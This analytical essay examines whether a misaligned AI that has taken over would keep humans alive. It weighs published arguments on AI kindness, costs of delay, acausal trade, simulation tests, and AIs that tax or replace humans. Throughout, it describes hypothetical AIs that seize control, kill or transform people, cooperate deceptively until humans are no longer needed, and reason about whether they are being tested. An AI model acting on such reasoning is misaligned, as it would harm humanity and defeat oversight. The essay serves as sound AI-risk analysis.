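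Such an agreement is harder to keep than to agree on. An AI that secretly kept building for one day would gain 0.6% of the total, hundreds of millions of times what it was giving up by waiting. The agreement would therefore need fast inspections and a penalty larger than any lead a cheat could gain before the other side noticed. Waste heat would help with the inspections, because a large industry can't easily hide its infrared. For the penalty, each AI could leave some of its factories where the other could seize them. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's programs, or jointly build a new system to carry out the agreement for both.

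Waiting is harder when there are more rivals. If nine out of ten equal AIs wait for one doubling and the tenth doesn't, the tenth raises its share from 10% to 18%. Greenblatt makes the same point about AIs that don't want rapid growth: if even some of the others do, the expansion goes ahead unless the rest make a deal with them or fight them. But the nine that waited would still own 82% between them, so together they could probably force the tenth to stop.

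The AIs would have much stronger reasons than human survival to make an agreement. In a race, they would all be tempted to launch poorly tested probes, and a war could destroy much of what they are fighting over. An AI that could lose a sixth of everything in a month has a powerful incentive to settle the division of resources first. Adding a clause that protects Earth to such an agreement would take almost nothing more. But if the AIs can't agree with that much at stake, a motive worth a billionth is very unlikely to make them.

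They would also have to settle it early. If their industries doubled every 30 days, the heat they gave off would pass the 1% limit after about six months. By eighteen months, it would be around forty times the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun. An agreement reached that late could protect only people who were already in shelters.

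## Letting humans die by not bothering

An AI with enough time to move its industry into space before Earth overheats still has to plan the move. If it doesn't plan one, billions of people could die even though the AI never decided to kill them.

A misaligned AI could let humans die in three ways. It may have no reason to spare them (indifference). It may have a small reason to spare them but never act on it (inaction). Or it may act on that reason by making something it likes better than the people now living (diversion).

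An AI's neglect would kill people only if its other activities were lethal to anyone it didn't protect. Humans do nothing to protect the microbes deep beneath the seafloor, which survive because human activity hardly reaches them. An AI that settled on distant asteroids and forgot about Earth would likewise leave people much as they were. Rapid industrial growth on Earth, however, would kill people if the AI did nothing to protect them. Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that even AIs with no interest in rapid growth might kill people as a side effect of whatever else they did.

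Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's activities have an 80% chance of killing everyone unless it takes precautions, and that it has a 10% chance of neglecting to take them. The chance that everyone dies from this neglect is then 8%. If the activities had only a 20% chance of killing everyone without precautions, that figure would be 2%.

The harm from neglect also depends on where people live. On a livable Earth they feed themselves, and the AI only has to keep its own projects from ruining the planet. People in a shelter depend on the AI's machines for air, food and light, so an unrepaired breakdown could kill them within days. Although a shelter takes fewer resources than keeping Earth livable, it therefore needs more sustained attention from the AI.

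### No reason to spare anyone

*The Sun is big* illustrates indifference with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't give it to a stranger for that reason alone. Giving money away at random wouldn't help the stranger much either, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and the things he could spend $77 on far outnumber that.

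Yudkowsky compares the hope of paying an AI to let sunlight reach Earth with the hope of selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie that highly, he would buy it from someone who charged less.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a pile of forty-one stones. Keeping such a pile at home would take almost no effort, but hardly anyone does. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the little sugar that would keep its ants well fed. By the same reasoning, an AI would set aside the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need only if it cared more about keeping humans alive than about anything else it could do with that power.

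When the billionaire essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, several commenters thought Arnault was a bad example. He has given around $100 million to charity, which one of them puts at about 0.1% of his wealth. That is more than a million times the share of sunlight that Earth needs. Another pointed out that giving everyone $77 would take more than three times Arnault's fortune, whereas humanity needs only one Earth. A third replied that humans wouldn't be the only candidates, because if a late AI model gave its human ancestors a planet, all the earlier models might want one too.

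One commenter proposed a different analogy, in which Arnault takes over by force a company that makes $77 a year and expands it until it makes $170 billion a year. The former owner then asks for the $77 a year as a pension so as not to starve. The commenter expects the real Arnault would agree, but admits that a superintelligence might not.

The pension analogy describes humanity's position better, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. But the request seems reasonable only to someone who cares at least slightly about the former owner. Yudkowsky says he meant his analogy only to refute the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large, and it does refute that claim. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says the argument depends almost entirely on those words. The stones show this more clearly, since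 nobody thinks a pile of stones has a claim on anyone's sympathy.

### A small reason the AI never acts on

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still do nothing to help them, just as Greenblatt observes that human organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. One cause is transaction costs, the effort of finding out about a problem, deciding what to do and arranging it. If someone would pay one cent to fix a small problem and values their time at $20 an hour, they would have to notice it, choose a remedy and carry it out in less than two seconds for the effort to be worthwhile.

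A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* goes further. He argues that merely working out how much sunlight to spare probably costs an AI more than the sunlight is worth to it. He gives three reasons:

1. Looking after humans is a continuing task, and it grows as humanity does better.
2. It takes the largest share of the AI's computing at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI.
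3. Humans make every plan harder to calculate, much as a double pendulum is harder to predict than a single one. The AI would lose mathematical shortcuts at every level, down to the design of its hardware.

His comparison doesn't settle the matter. If the sunlight is worth less to the AI than the effort of thinking about it, the AI could save that effort by leaving the sunlight alone. The outcome depends on what happens when the AI doesn't think about it, and a Dyson swarm built without that thought would leave Earth dark. The effort of thinking should then be compared with v, the value the AI places on human survival.

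### How much attention human survival needs

We can roughly estimate a, the effort of noticing and organising human survival, by supposing that a million of the AI's minds work on it full time, one for every 8,000 people. If each mind uses 1,000 watts, fifty times as much as a human brain, together they use one gigawatt, about three billionths of a billionth of the Sun's output.

In the first weeks, that gigawatt would be one part in 20,000 of the world's energy supply. If the AI's industry doubles every 30 days and energy limits its growth, setting aside a gigawatt delays that growth by about three minutes. Computing power might be scarcer than energy. If the AI's computers use only 1% of the world's energy at first, the million minds take up 0.5% of its computing power. In the worst case, where computing power alone limits growth, the delay is about five hours.

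The table converts these and other demands into shares of the AI's total future resources, using Ord's rate of loss from cosmic expansion.

| Demand on the AI's attention | Resources lost, in parts per trillion |
|---|---|
| All growth stops for one minute while the AI decides | 0.0004 |
| A million minds work on human survival, and energy limits growth | 0.001 |
| A million minds work on human survival, and computing limits growth | 0.1 |
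| Planning around humans makes all growth 0.1% slower for a year | 0.2 |
| All growth stops for a day while the AI decides | 0.5 |
| Humans make every calculation a billionth harder, everywhere and for ever | 1,000 |

Except in the last row, these losses are much smaller than the 16 parts per trillion that a patient AI would lose by delaying its expansion for 30 days. An AI willing to accept that delay would hardly be deterred by the thinking. The attention required could change an AI's decision only if its motive was worth about a trillionth or less.

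The commenter's third reason requires the case in the last row. Humans would complicate plans on Earth, where a power station might overheat the farms around it, but a factory near another star wouldn't have to plan around people. Even if humans made every calculation in the solar system 1% harder for as long as the Sun shone, the AI would lose only about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ of its total future resources. For the loss to be much larger, the complication would have to affect machines that never came near a human. A rule about humans might do this if every mind carried a copy, but a one-kilobyte rule would fill only a trillionth of a memory of a million billion bytes. The AI could avoid even this by leaving the rule out of minds that didn't need it.

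### Why an AI might get round to it

Greenblatt thinks it "plausible but unlikely" that AIs would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, understand this, and still never do it. He suggests that AIs carrying out a massive industrial expansion may be better able than people to act on tiny priorities.

An AI could hardly fail to notice that its plans affect humans, because they already live on the site where it wants to build and use the power stations it wants to take over. This differs from a question like whether to keep forty-one stones at home, which nobody has to decide because it never comes up. A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* argues that the AI can't avoid choosing what happens to people who already exist.

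The AI could still keep putting off the decision about whether to keep humans alive. Suppose it deals with matters strictly in order of importance, and human survival is worth a trillionth of its total future resources. If no two matters overlap in value, at most a trillion of them can be worth that much. A billion minds that each settled one matter an hour would finish the list in about six weeks, using a trillion watts, or roughly 5% of the world's present energy supply. Assuming monthly doublings, the AI has about six months before its waste heat noticeably warms the planet, so it would reach human survival in time. If human survival were worth only a thousandth as much, the list could be a thousand times longer and take more than a century. An AI that paid attention to deadlines would get to human survival sooner, since it is more urgent than most other matters.

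The AI would also need to decide only once whether to protect humans. It could give one system a fixed budget and the power to veto any project that would harm people on Earth. People do something similar when they create a national park, whose boundaries usually last without a yearly vote. A fixed budget would also address the worry that a thriving humanity would need more and more computing.

The arrangement would last only if later versions of the AI left it in place. One participant in the thread about slightly "nice" AIs expects competing AIs to modify themselves to stop wasting resources. Christiano considers the selection pressure against a tiny amount of kindness trivial, because an AI with it grows almost as fast as one without. Someone replies that an AI could fall into the view that only winning matters and deliberately stop spending resources on kindness, without any gradual selection.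 That is a serious danger while AIs are racing each other. Once an AI has won, it has little to gain from removing its kindness, and any safeguards that protect its other goals from change would protect that kindness too.

### What human generosity can and can't show

The main reply to the idea that small shares get no attention is Christiano's comparison with human spending, where a trillionth is about $100 a year. In an exchange reproduced in the same thread, he says humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources (about $100 million a year) to protect what weaker beings want.

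This is good evidence that people act on concerns worth a millionth, but poor evidence about concerns worth a trillionth, because we only observe concerns large enough for someone to have organised around them. If all of humanity together cared about something enough to spend $100 a year on it, probably nobody would ever act on it, because organising the effort would cost more than that.

But this weakness in the comparison favours humans. Organising takes some minimum effort, and its importance depends on the resources available. One administrator paid $50,000 a year would use 500 times a trillionth of humanity's income, which is about $100. A trillionth of the AI's resources is some 400 million stars. Running a million minds would take a negligible part of that, so an AI could act on much smaller shares of its resources than humanity can.

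### A small reason that leads to something else

An AI with plenty of attention to spare could still divert the resources people need to survive. The spare attention may even make this more likely, because an AI that thinks for longer will find more other uses for those resources.

Soares argues in his exchange with Christiano that if sparing humans is close to something even better, the AI might as well spend the resources on that instead, however small they are. His example is an offer to satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5. He might accept, but he would turn it down if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, after which they might no longer be much like fish.

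A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* describes a more extreme case. An AI might prefer a world with one more happy human, other things being equal, but its real goal is a particular computation that human brains happen to perform. If unconstrained, it would fill the world with chips that imitated that part of the brain. Another commenter imagines a late AI model that could use a simulation of Earth in 1999 for research as effectively as the real planet, with far fewer resources.

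Whether living people lose out depends on how the AI values the alternative. Suppose it sets aside one part per trillion for anything resembling humans, and a shelter for everyone would use 0.2 of that. It could use the same resources to make artificial beings that it values ten times as much. There are then three possibilities:

- If each additional artificial being is worth as much as the last, the whole budget goes to them and everyone now living dies.
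- If the AI's appetite for artificial beings levels off, it may have something left for a shelter.
- If it separately wants the people who already exist to survive, and values that at more than 0.2 parts per trillion, it builds the shelter whatever else it makes.

Christiano replies to Soares that people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask what it wanted, see that it didn't want to die, and try something else. Soares responds that the species might agree to each step and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start. Christiano is describing concern for particular beings, while the fish example involves concern for a kind of being that someone could improve. Neither shows which kind of concern an AI would have.

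Timing gives living people some protection. The AI could make artificial beings at any point in the next few billion years, but it can keep the present population alive only if it acts within the first months. An AI that was still deciding what it wanted would therefore have a reason to keep people alive in the meantime, if it could spare the resources for a shelter.

### A human test: threatened species

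Humans already treat many species roughly as an AI might treat people. Farming, fishing and building kill these species as a side effect, even though many people would rather they survived and protecting them would cost a small share of the world's income.

In *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, McCarthy, Donald and colleagues (2012) estimated the cost of reducing extinction risk for all known threatened species. They asked experts on 211 threatened bird species how much was being spent on each one, and how much it would cost to move it to a lower category of extinction risk within ten years. They used a statistical model to extend the answers to all 1,115 threatened birds in the study, and data from New Zealand to help extend them to other plants and animals. The total came to between $3.41 billion and $4.76 billion a year. The higher figure is about one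 part in 20,000 of a world income of $100 trillion.

Actual spending covered 12% of what the typical bird species in the sample needed, and only seven of the 211 species received more than 90%. Protecting the world's most important wildlife sites as well would have brought the total to $78.1 billion a year, still less than a fifth of what consumers spent on soft drinks.

Both sides can use these numbers. People didn't pay most of a small bill, as Greenblatt's observation would suggest. But the shortfall that McCarthy and colleagues report implies that the birds were still getting between $100 million and $150 million a year. That is about a millionth of world income, or a million times Christiano's trillionth.

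Later studies measure neglect in different ways and get very different results:

| Study | Threatened species counted | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| HKU's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) | All | Almost 94% received no support from nearly 15,000 funded projects |
| *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* (2024) | Land species | Protection was absent or notably insufficient for 58% |
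| *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (2025) | 12,574 in well-studied animal groups | 41% had no documented conservation action |

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) figures cover projects aimed at particular species, so they miss animals that benefit from a nature reserve. According to the 2024 study, some species with no recorded help may be getting help that the main databases leave out. Spending on conservation as a whole is also much larger than spending on single species. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (2021) cites an estimate that major conservation programmes spent $21.5 billion a year in the late 2000s, several times the species bill that McCarthy and colleagues calculated. Much of that money pays for managing reserves, which protects only some threatened species.

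The shortfall alone doesn't prove that people fail to act on what they care about, because they may care too little to pay the full cost. The distribution of the money is more revealing. According to HKU, nearly a third of it went to species that weren't threatened. Among reptiles, seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the funds, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are at risk. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* (2020) reports that vertebrates received 468 times as much per species as invertebrates in the European Union's LIFE programme. People who want to save wildlife seem to divert the money to the animals they like best.

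McCarthy and colleagues found that the birds closest to extinction generally need less money than the others, because they live in smaller areas. Yet the 2025 study of past conservation efforts found that critically endangered species were less likely than near-threatened ones to have any recorded help. The two studies cover different groups of animals, but they suggest that people don't always help a species even when helping is cheap.

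The Java stingaree, a small, plain ray from shallow Indonesian waters, shows how neglect becomes dangerous when combined with a lethal activity. Scientists described it in 1864, and it had been listed as critically endangered since 2006. *Too threatened to try* (2026) calls it the first marine fish known to have died out because of human activities, and says researchers had paid it very little attention. That neglect would not have harmed the ray if people had left its waters alone.

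Keeping humans alive would be easier for an AI than saving wildlife is for people. Conservation needs separate plans for thousands of species, agreement among many governments, and money from rich countries for work in poorer ones. An AI that had won outright would have only one species to protect and no one to persuade, and humans could tell it what they needed. The task would also take a billionth of its resources or less, compared with one part in 20,000 for conservation. These differences make inaction much less likely than the wildlife record suggests. They do less to rule out diversion, because the sea turtles' advantage over the lizards has little to do with how hard either is to save.

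## Small preferences about humans and payments for keeping them alive

An AI needs a reason to spare humans, no matter how carefully it thinks about them. In the comparison it faces, that reason is represented by v, the net value it gets from human survival. If the AI would rather have humans gone, v is negative.

### Why a little kindness may be likely

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring that the weak beings that actually exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. Someone who only liked how cows look might replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. Christiano thinks people also care slightly about what real cows want, and that they kill cows only when it brings a meaningful benefit.

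He estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weak beings. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, he asks what justifies confidence that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. A single example can't show that kindness is common, but it is evidence against kindness being extremely rare.

One objection is that every species might notice its own oddities and assume other minds share them. Christiano accepts this for art, because humans would never have asked whether AIs like art if they didn't like it themselves. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI would kill it.

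He also argues that a mind with many different preferences has more chances of having a kind one. If it has n independent preferences, and each has a chance p of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a hundred independent preferences, and each has a probability p of 1% of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. If the AI weights its preferences equally, it devotes 1% of its resources to a single kind one, far more than human survival needs. But if p is one in a trillion, the AI needs a trillion independent preferences to reach 63%. Preferences that come from the same training are unlikely to be that independent, so the argument depends mainly on p.

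Yudkowsky thinks p is close to zero for AIs because human kindness arose from a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if so many things made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some kindness-producing features of their own. If ten independent causes of similar size add together, the total varies less than a third as much, relative to its average, as it would with one cause. This works only if the causes add, because if kindness requires all ten, a mind lacking any one of them won't be kind at all.

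Christiano finds one of Yudkowsky's contrasts between humans and AIs convincing. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. This training could eventually remove kindness, but Christiano thinks it would do so only if kindness made the AI perform worse.

### What AIs learn from people

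Current models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and considerate. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that this could give AIs enough regard for humans to keep them alive. He compares this regard to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most wouldn't want it to die out if they could save it safely with a trivial amount of resources.

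A commenter under his post objects that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and other species, so AIs that learn from humans may be no better. The record is worst where people gained substantially from the harm, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that would gain almost nothing from harming humans.

A more serious difficulty is that considerate behaviour doesn't prove that a model cares. Training rewards a considerate answer whether it comes from concern for the user or from a prediction of what the user will like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of their online supplement, that AIs are unlikely to have a human sense of honour. They compare honour with curiosity, an emotion that is useful to people but isn't the only way to get the same results. If kindness is similar, an AI could cooperate with people because it calculates that doing so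 benefits it, and stop once it no longer needs them.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's trained kindness to lead to different behavior in new circumstances, just as people with appetites shaped by evolution now eat ice cream and use condoms. Christiano finds it inconsistent to rely on this example while accepting that human kindness survived the same change in circumstances. He also points out that AIs have extra reasons to become kind, since they imitate kind people and do better in training when they treat people well. He thinks this makes a near-zero probability of kindness hard to defend, though he doesn't claim that it guarantees kindness.

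The supplement also says a superintelligence would have no reason to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe on us". That may be true, but keeping humans alive would take only a tiny fraction. An AI could break every promise to share its power and still care enough about people to keep them alive.

### Caring about humans without keeping them as they are

Soares accepts that current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubts that the AI's concern would take that form. He calls this kind of concern "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many connotations. He thinks many different motives could fit Christiano's description, and most of them would turn out badly for people.

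For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people might avoid destroying themselves. Or it might try to satisfy the preferences of a baby, who has no settled view about whether to grow up. Soares thinks the AI would be able to resolve such cases, but would do so according to its own values, which might lead it to change people beyond recognition.

He doubts that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. As in his fish example, he expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would rather improve it than give it what it wanted. If he is right, human behaviour is poor evidence that AIs will respect the wishes of weaker beings. Christiano thinks ordinary people who wanted to help would respect a species' independence as well as its wish to live.

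Soares's examples are better evidence that an AI might give people a bad future than that it would kill them. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human preferences to learn that most people want to live. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and alter them, though he remained unsure.

Nesov suggests a simpler way for an AI to care about humans, which is to treat humanity and its surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power and leave it alone. The AI would then have far fewer decisions to make about what people really want, but it would still have to decide which outside influences to allow and whether to stop people from destroying themselves.

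Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, gives a reason to expect replacement. He thinks an AI might start with something like human kindness, but that the concept would break down as the AI thought more deeply. It might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. He compares this to how someone from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people give nothing to the gods of the sky. Modern people don't feel they have abandoned a value, because they no longer think those gods exist. Habryka expects an AI's ideas of "preferences" and "existing beings" to change just as much.

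Christiano replies that complete impartiality between existing and possible beings is unusual outside utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most welfare overall. Greenblatt adds that if Habryka were right about reflection in general, humans who thought for long enough would presumably choose to end human life in favour of something better, which he finds implausible. He also expects many agents to make binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so their earlier preferences could still influence what they do.

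Replacement is the stronger of these threats to human survival, because an AI could fully understand that people want to live and still give that wish no special weight.

### Reasons to want humans gone

If random variation can give an AI a tiny amount of kindness, it might also produce a tiny amount of malice. A participant in another discussion with Christiano asks why an AI couldn't spend a trillionth of its resources on enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power over others. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. But he thinks training gives an AI much less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans, because spite brings a model no obvious benefit. The other participant suggests that spite might still arise if developers train AIs to compete with one another, or if they try to teach AIs justice and accidentally teach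 them to want revenge.

An AI could also want Earth for another purpose without disliking anyone, such as preserving it as a museum of life before humans or building something there that it couldn't build elsewhere. This has a different effect from dislike, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI values human survival at 100 parts per trillion of its total future resources if people stay on a livable Earth, but at only 50 if they live in a shelter elsewhere. Leaving Earth livable would take 20 parts per trillion of those resources, and providing the shelter would take 5.

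- If it has no other preferences about Earth or humans, it leaves Earth livable, because that brings it a net 80, compared with 45 for the shelter.
- If it values another use of Earth at 200, it takes the planet but still builds the shelter.
- If it values the absence of humans at 200, its net value for their survival is −100 on Earth and −150 in a shelter, so it eliminates them even if a shelter is free.

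Goals about humans could also come from training, because people are constantly present as users and judges of the AI's work. Greenblatt thinks an AI might adopt such goals as a rough substitute for what its developers wanted. In his notes for Redwood Research, he imagines an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. A commenter on the notes expects crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work around the clock. Neither AI hates people, but the first would fundamentally change who they are, and the second would not need real humans.

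Greenblatt doubts that an active wish to kill or transform living people would usually survive reflection. An AI that examined its goals would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the condition of living humans. For example, if training had taught it to seek human approval, it might conclude that it really wanted approval from any source, or simply a high score. It could then get that without doing anything to existing people.

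This reasoning is plausible, but a wish to protect the humans who are alive now is just as specific, and Habryka expects reflection to remove it in the same way. So Greenblatt's argument makes strongly negative values of v less likely without making positive ones more likely. It also fails for dislikes that remain harmful when they become more general. For instance, an AI that disliked all unpredictable beings would still dislike humans.

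### Aliens it might meet later

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive in exchange for payment. As it expanded through the universe, it could meet an alien civilisation willing to pay for human survival. Greenblatt thinks most alien civilisations may have better uses for their resources, but that a tiny fraction could pay enough.

Sparing Earth might delay the AI by 30 days, which would lose a patient AI 16 parts per trillion of its resources, or about 6.4 billion stars. If the AI saw a 1% chance of meeting an interested buyer, it would want a payment at least a hundred times as large as its loss, or 640 billion stars. A civilisation as large as the AI's would have to spend about 1.6 billionths of its resources to pay that.

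The main objection is that the AI could sell something that takes far fewer resources to keep than living people. Soares thinks it might scan human brains before killing everyone and store the scans in case an alien civilisation wanted them. Suppose a scan takes up a billion billion bytes and storing each byte takes a thousand carbon atoms. The scans of all eight billion people would then weigh about 160 tonnes. The AI could carry them anywhere, and they wouldn't need air, food or a stable climate.

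A buyer who cared about human minds might accept the scans and later run them somewhere pleasant. For people who don't count an upload as survival, this would still be death. Living humans would be worth more than scans only if the buyer valued unbroken physical survival, or paid more when the AI hadn't killed anyone. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes adds that the aliens would need an unusually specific kind of kindness, in which a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for their regret at the loss of humans.

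Outsiders might also pay to have humans harmed. Greenblatt says it is unclear why anyone would pay to kill a powerless group of humans, but that someone could use the possibility to threaten others who cared about them. He thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

### Agents it can never meet

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agents can trade without any contact. This idea, called acausal trade, depends on the agents' choices being correlated. Suppose two agents reason in almost the same way, and each can use a small share of its resources to do something the other values. If one decides to help, the other has probably reached the same decision, so each has a reason to help even though neither can check that the other does.

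The other agents could include humans in branches of reality where AI development went well. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is controversial among physicists, random quantum events split the world into branches that can't affect one another. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans in successful branches spend some of their resources on what misaligned AIs want. In return, the AIs would spare humans in the branches they control.

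Let p be the combined weight of the branches where humans succeed, and let the AI control the rest. Successful humans spend a share f of their resources on the AI's goals, and sparing people loses the AI a share g of its own. Assuming equal resources in every branch and no transaction costs, the AI gains from the trade if

p × f > (1 − p) × g

The table gives the smallest f that would work. It uses Greenblatt's guess of a trillionth for uploads and the losses from cosmic expansion for the delays.

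| Weight of branches where humans succeed | To keep people as uploads | To keep Earth livable, with a 30-day delay | To keep Earth livable, with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 parts per trillion | 144 parts per trillion | 1,800 parts per trillion |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.02% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| One in a trillion | Everything | Impossible | Impossible |

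Soares's main objection is that p may be astronomically small. Someone can be 50% sure that humanity will succeed without half the branches succeeding, because the uncertainty may be about facts that are the same in every branch, such as how hard alignment is. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, he calculates, everything the survivors own couldn't buy even one star for the humans in the other branches. With 4 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, the limit is about 68 tosses.

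Matolcsi thinks success is much less predetermined. Small random events determine which people are born, who falls ill and which policies succeed, so they could change the outcome over a few decades. Soares agrees that branches which split off 50 years ago could differ greatly, but points out a trade-off. People in a recent branch would care most about those who died, since the dead would include copies of themselves and their families, but few of these branches might survive. More of the older branches might survive, but they would have far more lost populations to rescue.

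Humans might have to outbid other buyers. For example, Soares imagines an AI in another branch offering to make paperclips for an AI that wants them, in exchange for staples. An AI that only counts the effects it can physically cause would ignore all such offers, however generous.

### The possibility of a test

An AI that doesn't believe in trade without contact might still worry that its world is a simulation. Matolcsi therefore suggests that successful humans create many simulated worlds in which a young AI takes over, and watch what it does. To pass, the AI has to prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs and change its code so it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do both before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real.

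If an AI passed the test, Matolcsi would give it ten planets outside the simulation, minus a deduction for any people it killed. If it kept people alive only as uploads, he would give it at most two. An AI that took over the real Earth wouldn't know whether it was in this test. If sparing humans meant giving up one planet for a chance to win ten, it would gain on average as long as it thought it had more than a one-in-eleven chance of being in the simulation.

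Ten planets wouldn't compensate the AI for losing 6.4 billion stars through a 30-day delay. Matolcsi recognises that delay might be the AI's main loss and would pay it significantly more than it expected to lose. He thinks people alive today care enough about their families to spend one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources on such payments.

Running more simulations wouldn't necessarily make the offer more attractive. With N simulations, the odds that the AI is in one are N times higher, but each AI gets only 1/N of the total payment. For an AI that adds up its expected resources, these effects cancel, and the condition is the same as in the trade between branches. Soares therefore thinks the simulations make no real difference. Matolcsi thinks they could still influence an AI that reasons differently, especially one that mainly wants to survive and fears being switched off.

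The strongest objection is that the AI could also run simulations after taking over, and reward young AIs that ignored humans. If it had been much more likely to win than humans were, it could run far more simulations than they could. Matolcsi replies that the rewards would take up most of the resources, and that humans who want to save Earth would offer more than an AI that valued every planet equally. His reply is reasonable when p is fairly large, but if p is very small, humans would have too few resources to offer more than the AI.

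It is also hard to guess what the simulators want. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans, when they could equally reward an AI for achieving its own goals. Matolcsi considers successful humans the most obvious candidates, since they would have a special interest in this moment of history. But he admits that after a million years of safety, his future self might no longer want to give up ten planets for people in another branch. Promises made today may therefore be weak evidence of what anyone will eventually give.

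### Living off what humans produce

A more ordinary reason to keep people alive is what they produce. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that puts no value on human welfare but wants zinc, which humans produce. Humans can't punish it or escape. In each period it can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or tax people by taking some and leaving enough to make it worth their while to keep working.

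Stealing brings the AI S in the first period but only s in later ones, because people then have little reason to produce more. Taxing brings T every period, where S > T > s. Buying always brings less than taxing, so the AI never does it. If δ is the value it places on a gain one period later, relative to the same gain now, it taxes rather than steals when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose stealing brings the AI 100 in the first period and 10 in each later one, while taxing brings 30 in every period. The AI taxes if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a digital AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to tax, and compares it to a self-interested autocrat who lets his subjects prosper so that he can keep taxing them.

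The model assumes that the AI can't replace human output with something better. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage: a lawyer can gain by hiring an accountant even if she is better at both jobs. Similarly, the AI might be better than people at producing zinc but have more valuable work to do. It could then gain from human labour if people were going to be there anyway, but that doesn't mean keeping them is a better use of land and energy than building more machines.

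If the AI in the example can also replace people, patience has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI can spend one period clearing human farms and cities and building machines in their place. It gets nothing in that period and 60 in every later one. This is better than taxing when 60δ > 30, so an AI with δ above 0.5 replaces people. Any AI patient enough to tax them in the original model would therefore eliminate them here, unless it had another reason to keep them.

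Human work would probably be most valuable in the first months after a takeover, before the AI had enough robots. Saving the AI ten days would be worth about 5 parts per trillion. Afterwards, human output would matter very little, since the world economy now runs on about a twentieth of a trillionth of the Sun's power. Nesov draws the same conclusion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, though he adds that an AI with no use for human labour would have no reason to exploit people the way humans exploit farm animals.

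Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect. He suggests that people might pay it to limit the damage, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to arrange a deal. But they would still need to offer something the AI couldn't make more efficiently itself or simply take.

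## Whether the motives cancel, and which side is stronger

An AI acts on all its motives together, so the size of each one matters only relative to the others. An AI spares humans if the net value it gets from their survival (v) exceeds the combined total of the time and resources it gives up (c), the expected loss from leaving people alive (r), and the effort of arranging their survival (a), or v > c + r + a. The deciding term depends on whether the AI has already won, is racing other AIs, or could still lose to humans.

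### Three situations

Suppose a single AI is secure and patient, and keeping Earth livable delays it by 30 days, which loses it 16 parts per trillion of its total future resources. Its guards hold the chance of a human-built rival to one in a billion, and a rival could take a tenth of everything, so r is 101 parts per trillion. A million minds working on human survival add 0.1 parts per trillion, for a total of about 117. A motive worth one part in a billion is more than eight times that total, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI has such a motive.

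In this example, the AI has more to lose from people than from waiting for them, as it does whenever a rival could take more than about 1.5% of everything. Most of the published debate is about sunlight and delay, but for a secure AI the quality of its guards may matter more. Waiting also matters less as time passes. In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that after a few decades, giving humans a whole star would take less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources.

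If two equal AIs are racing, with industries that double every 30 days and no agreement between them, an AI that pauses for 30 days loses a sixth of all resources, or 167 billion parts per trillion. This is far larger than any other term. Greenblatt counts a motive as large if it is worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and even a motive worth a thousandth of all resources would justify a pause of only about four hours. If the AIs have an agreement that both can enforce, c falls back to about 18, and which side is stronger again depends on v.

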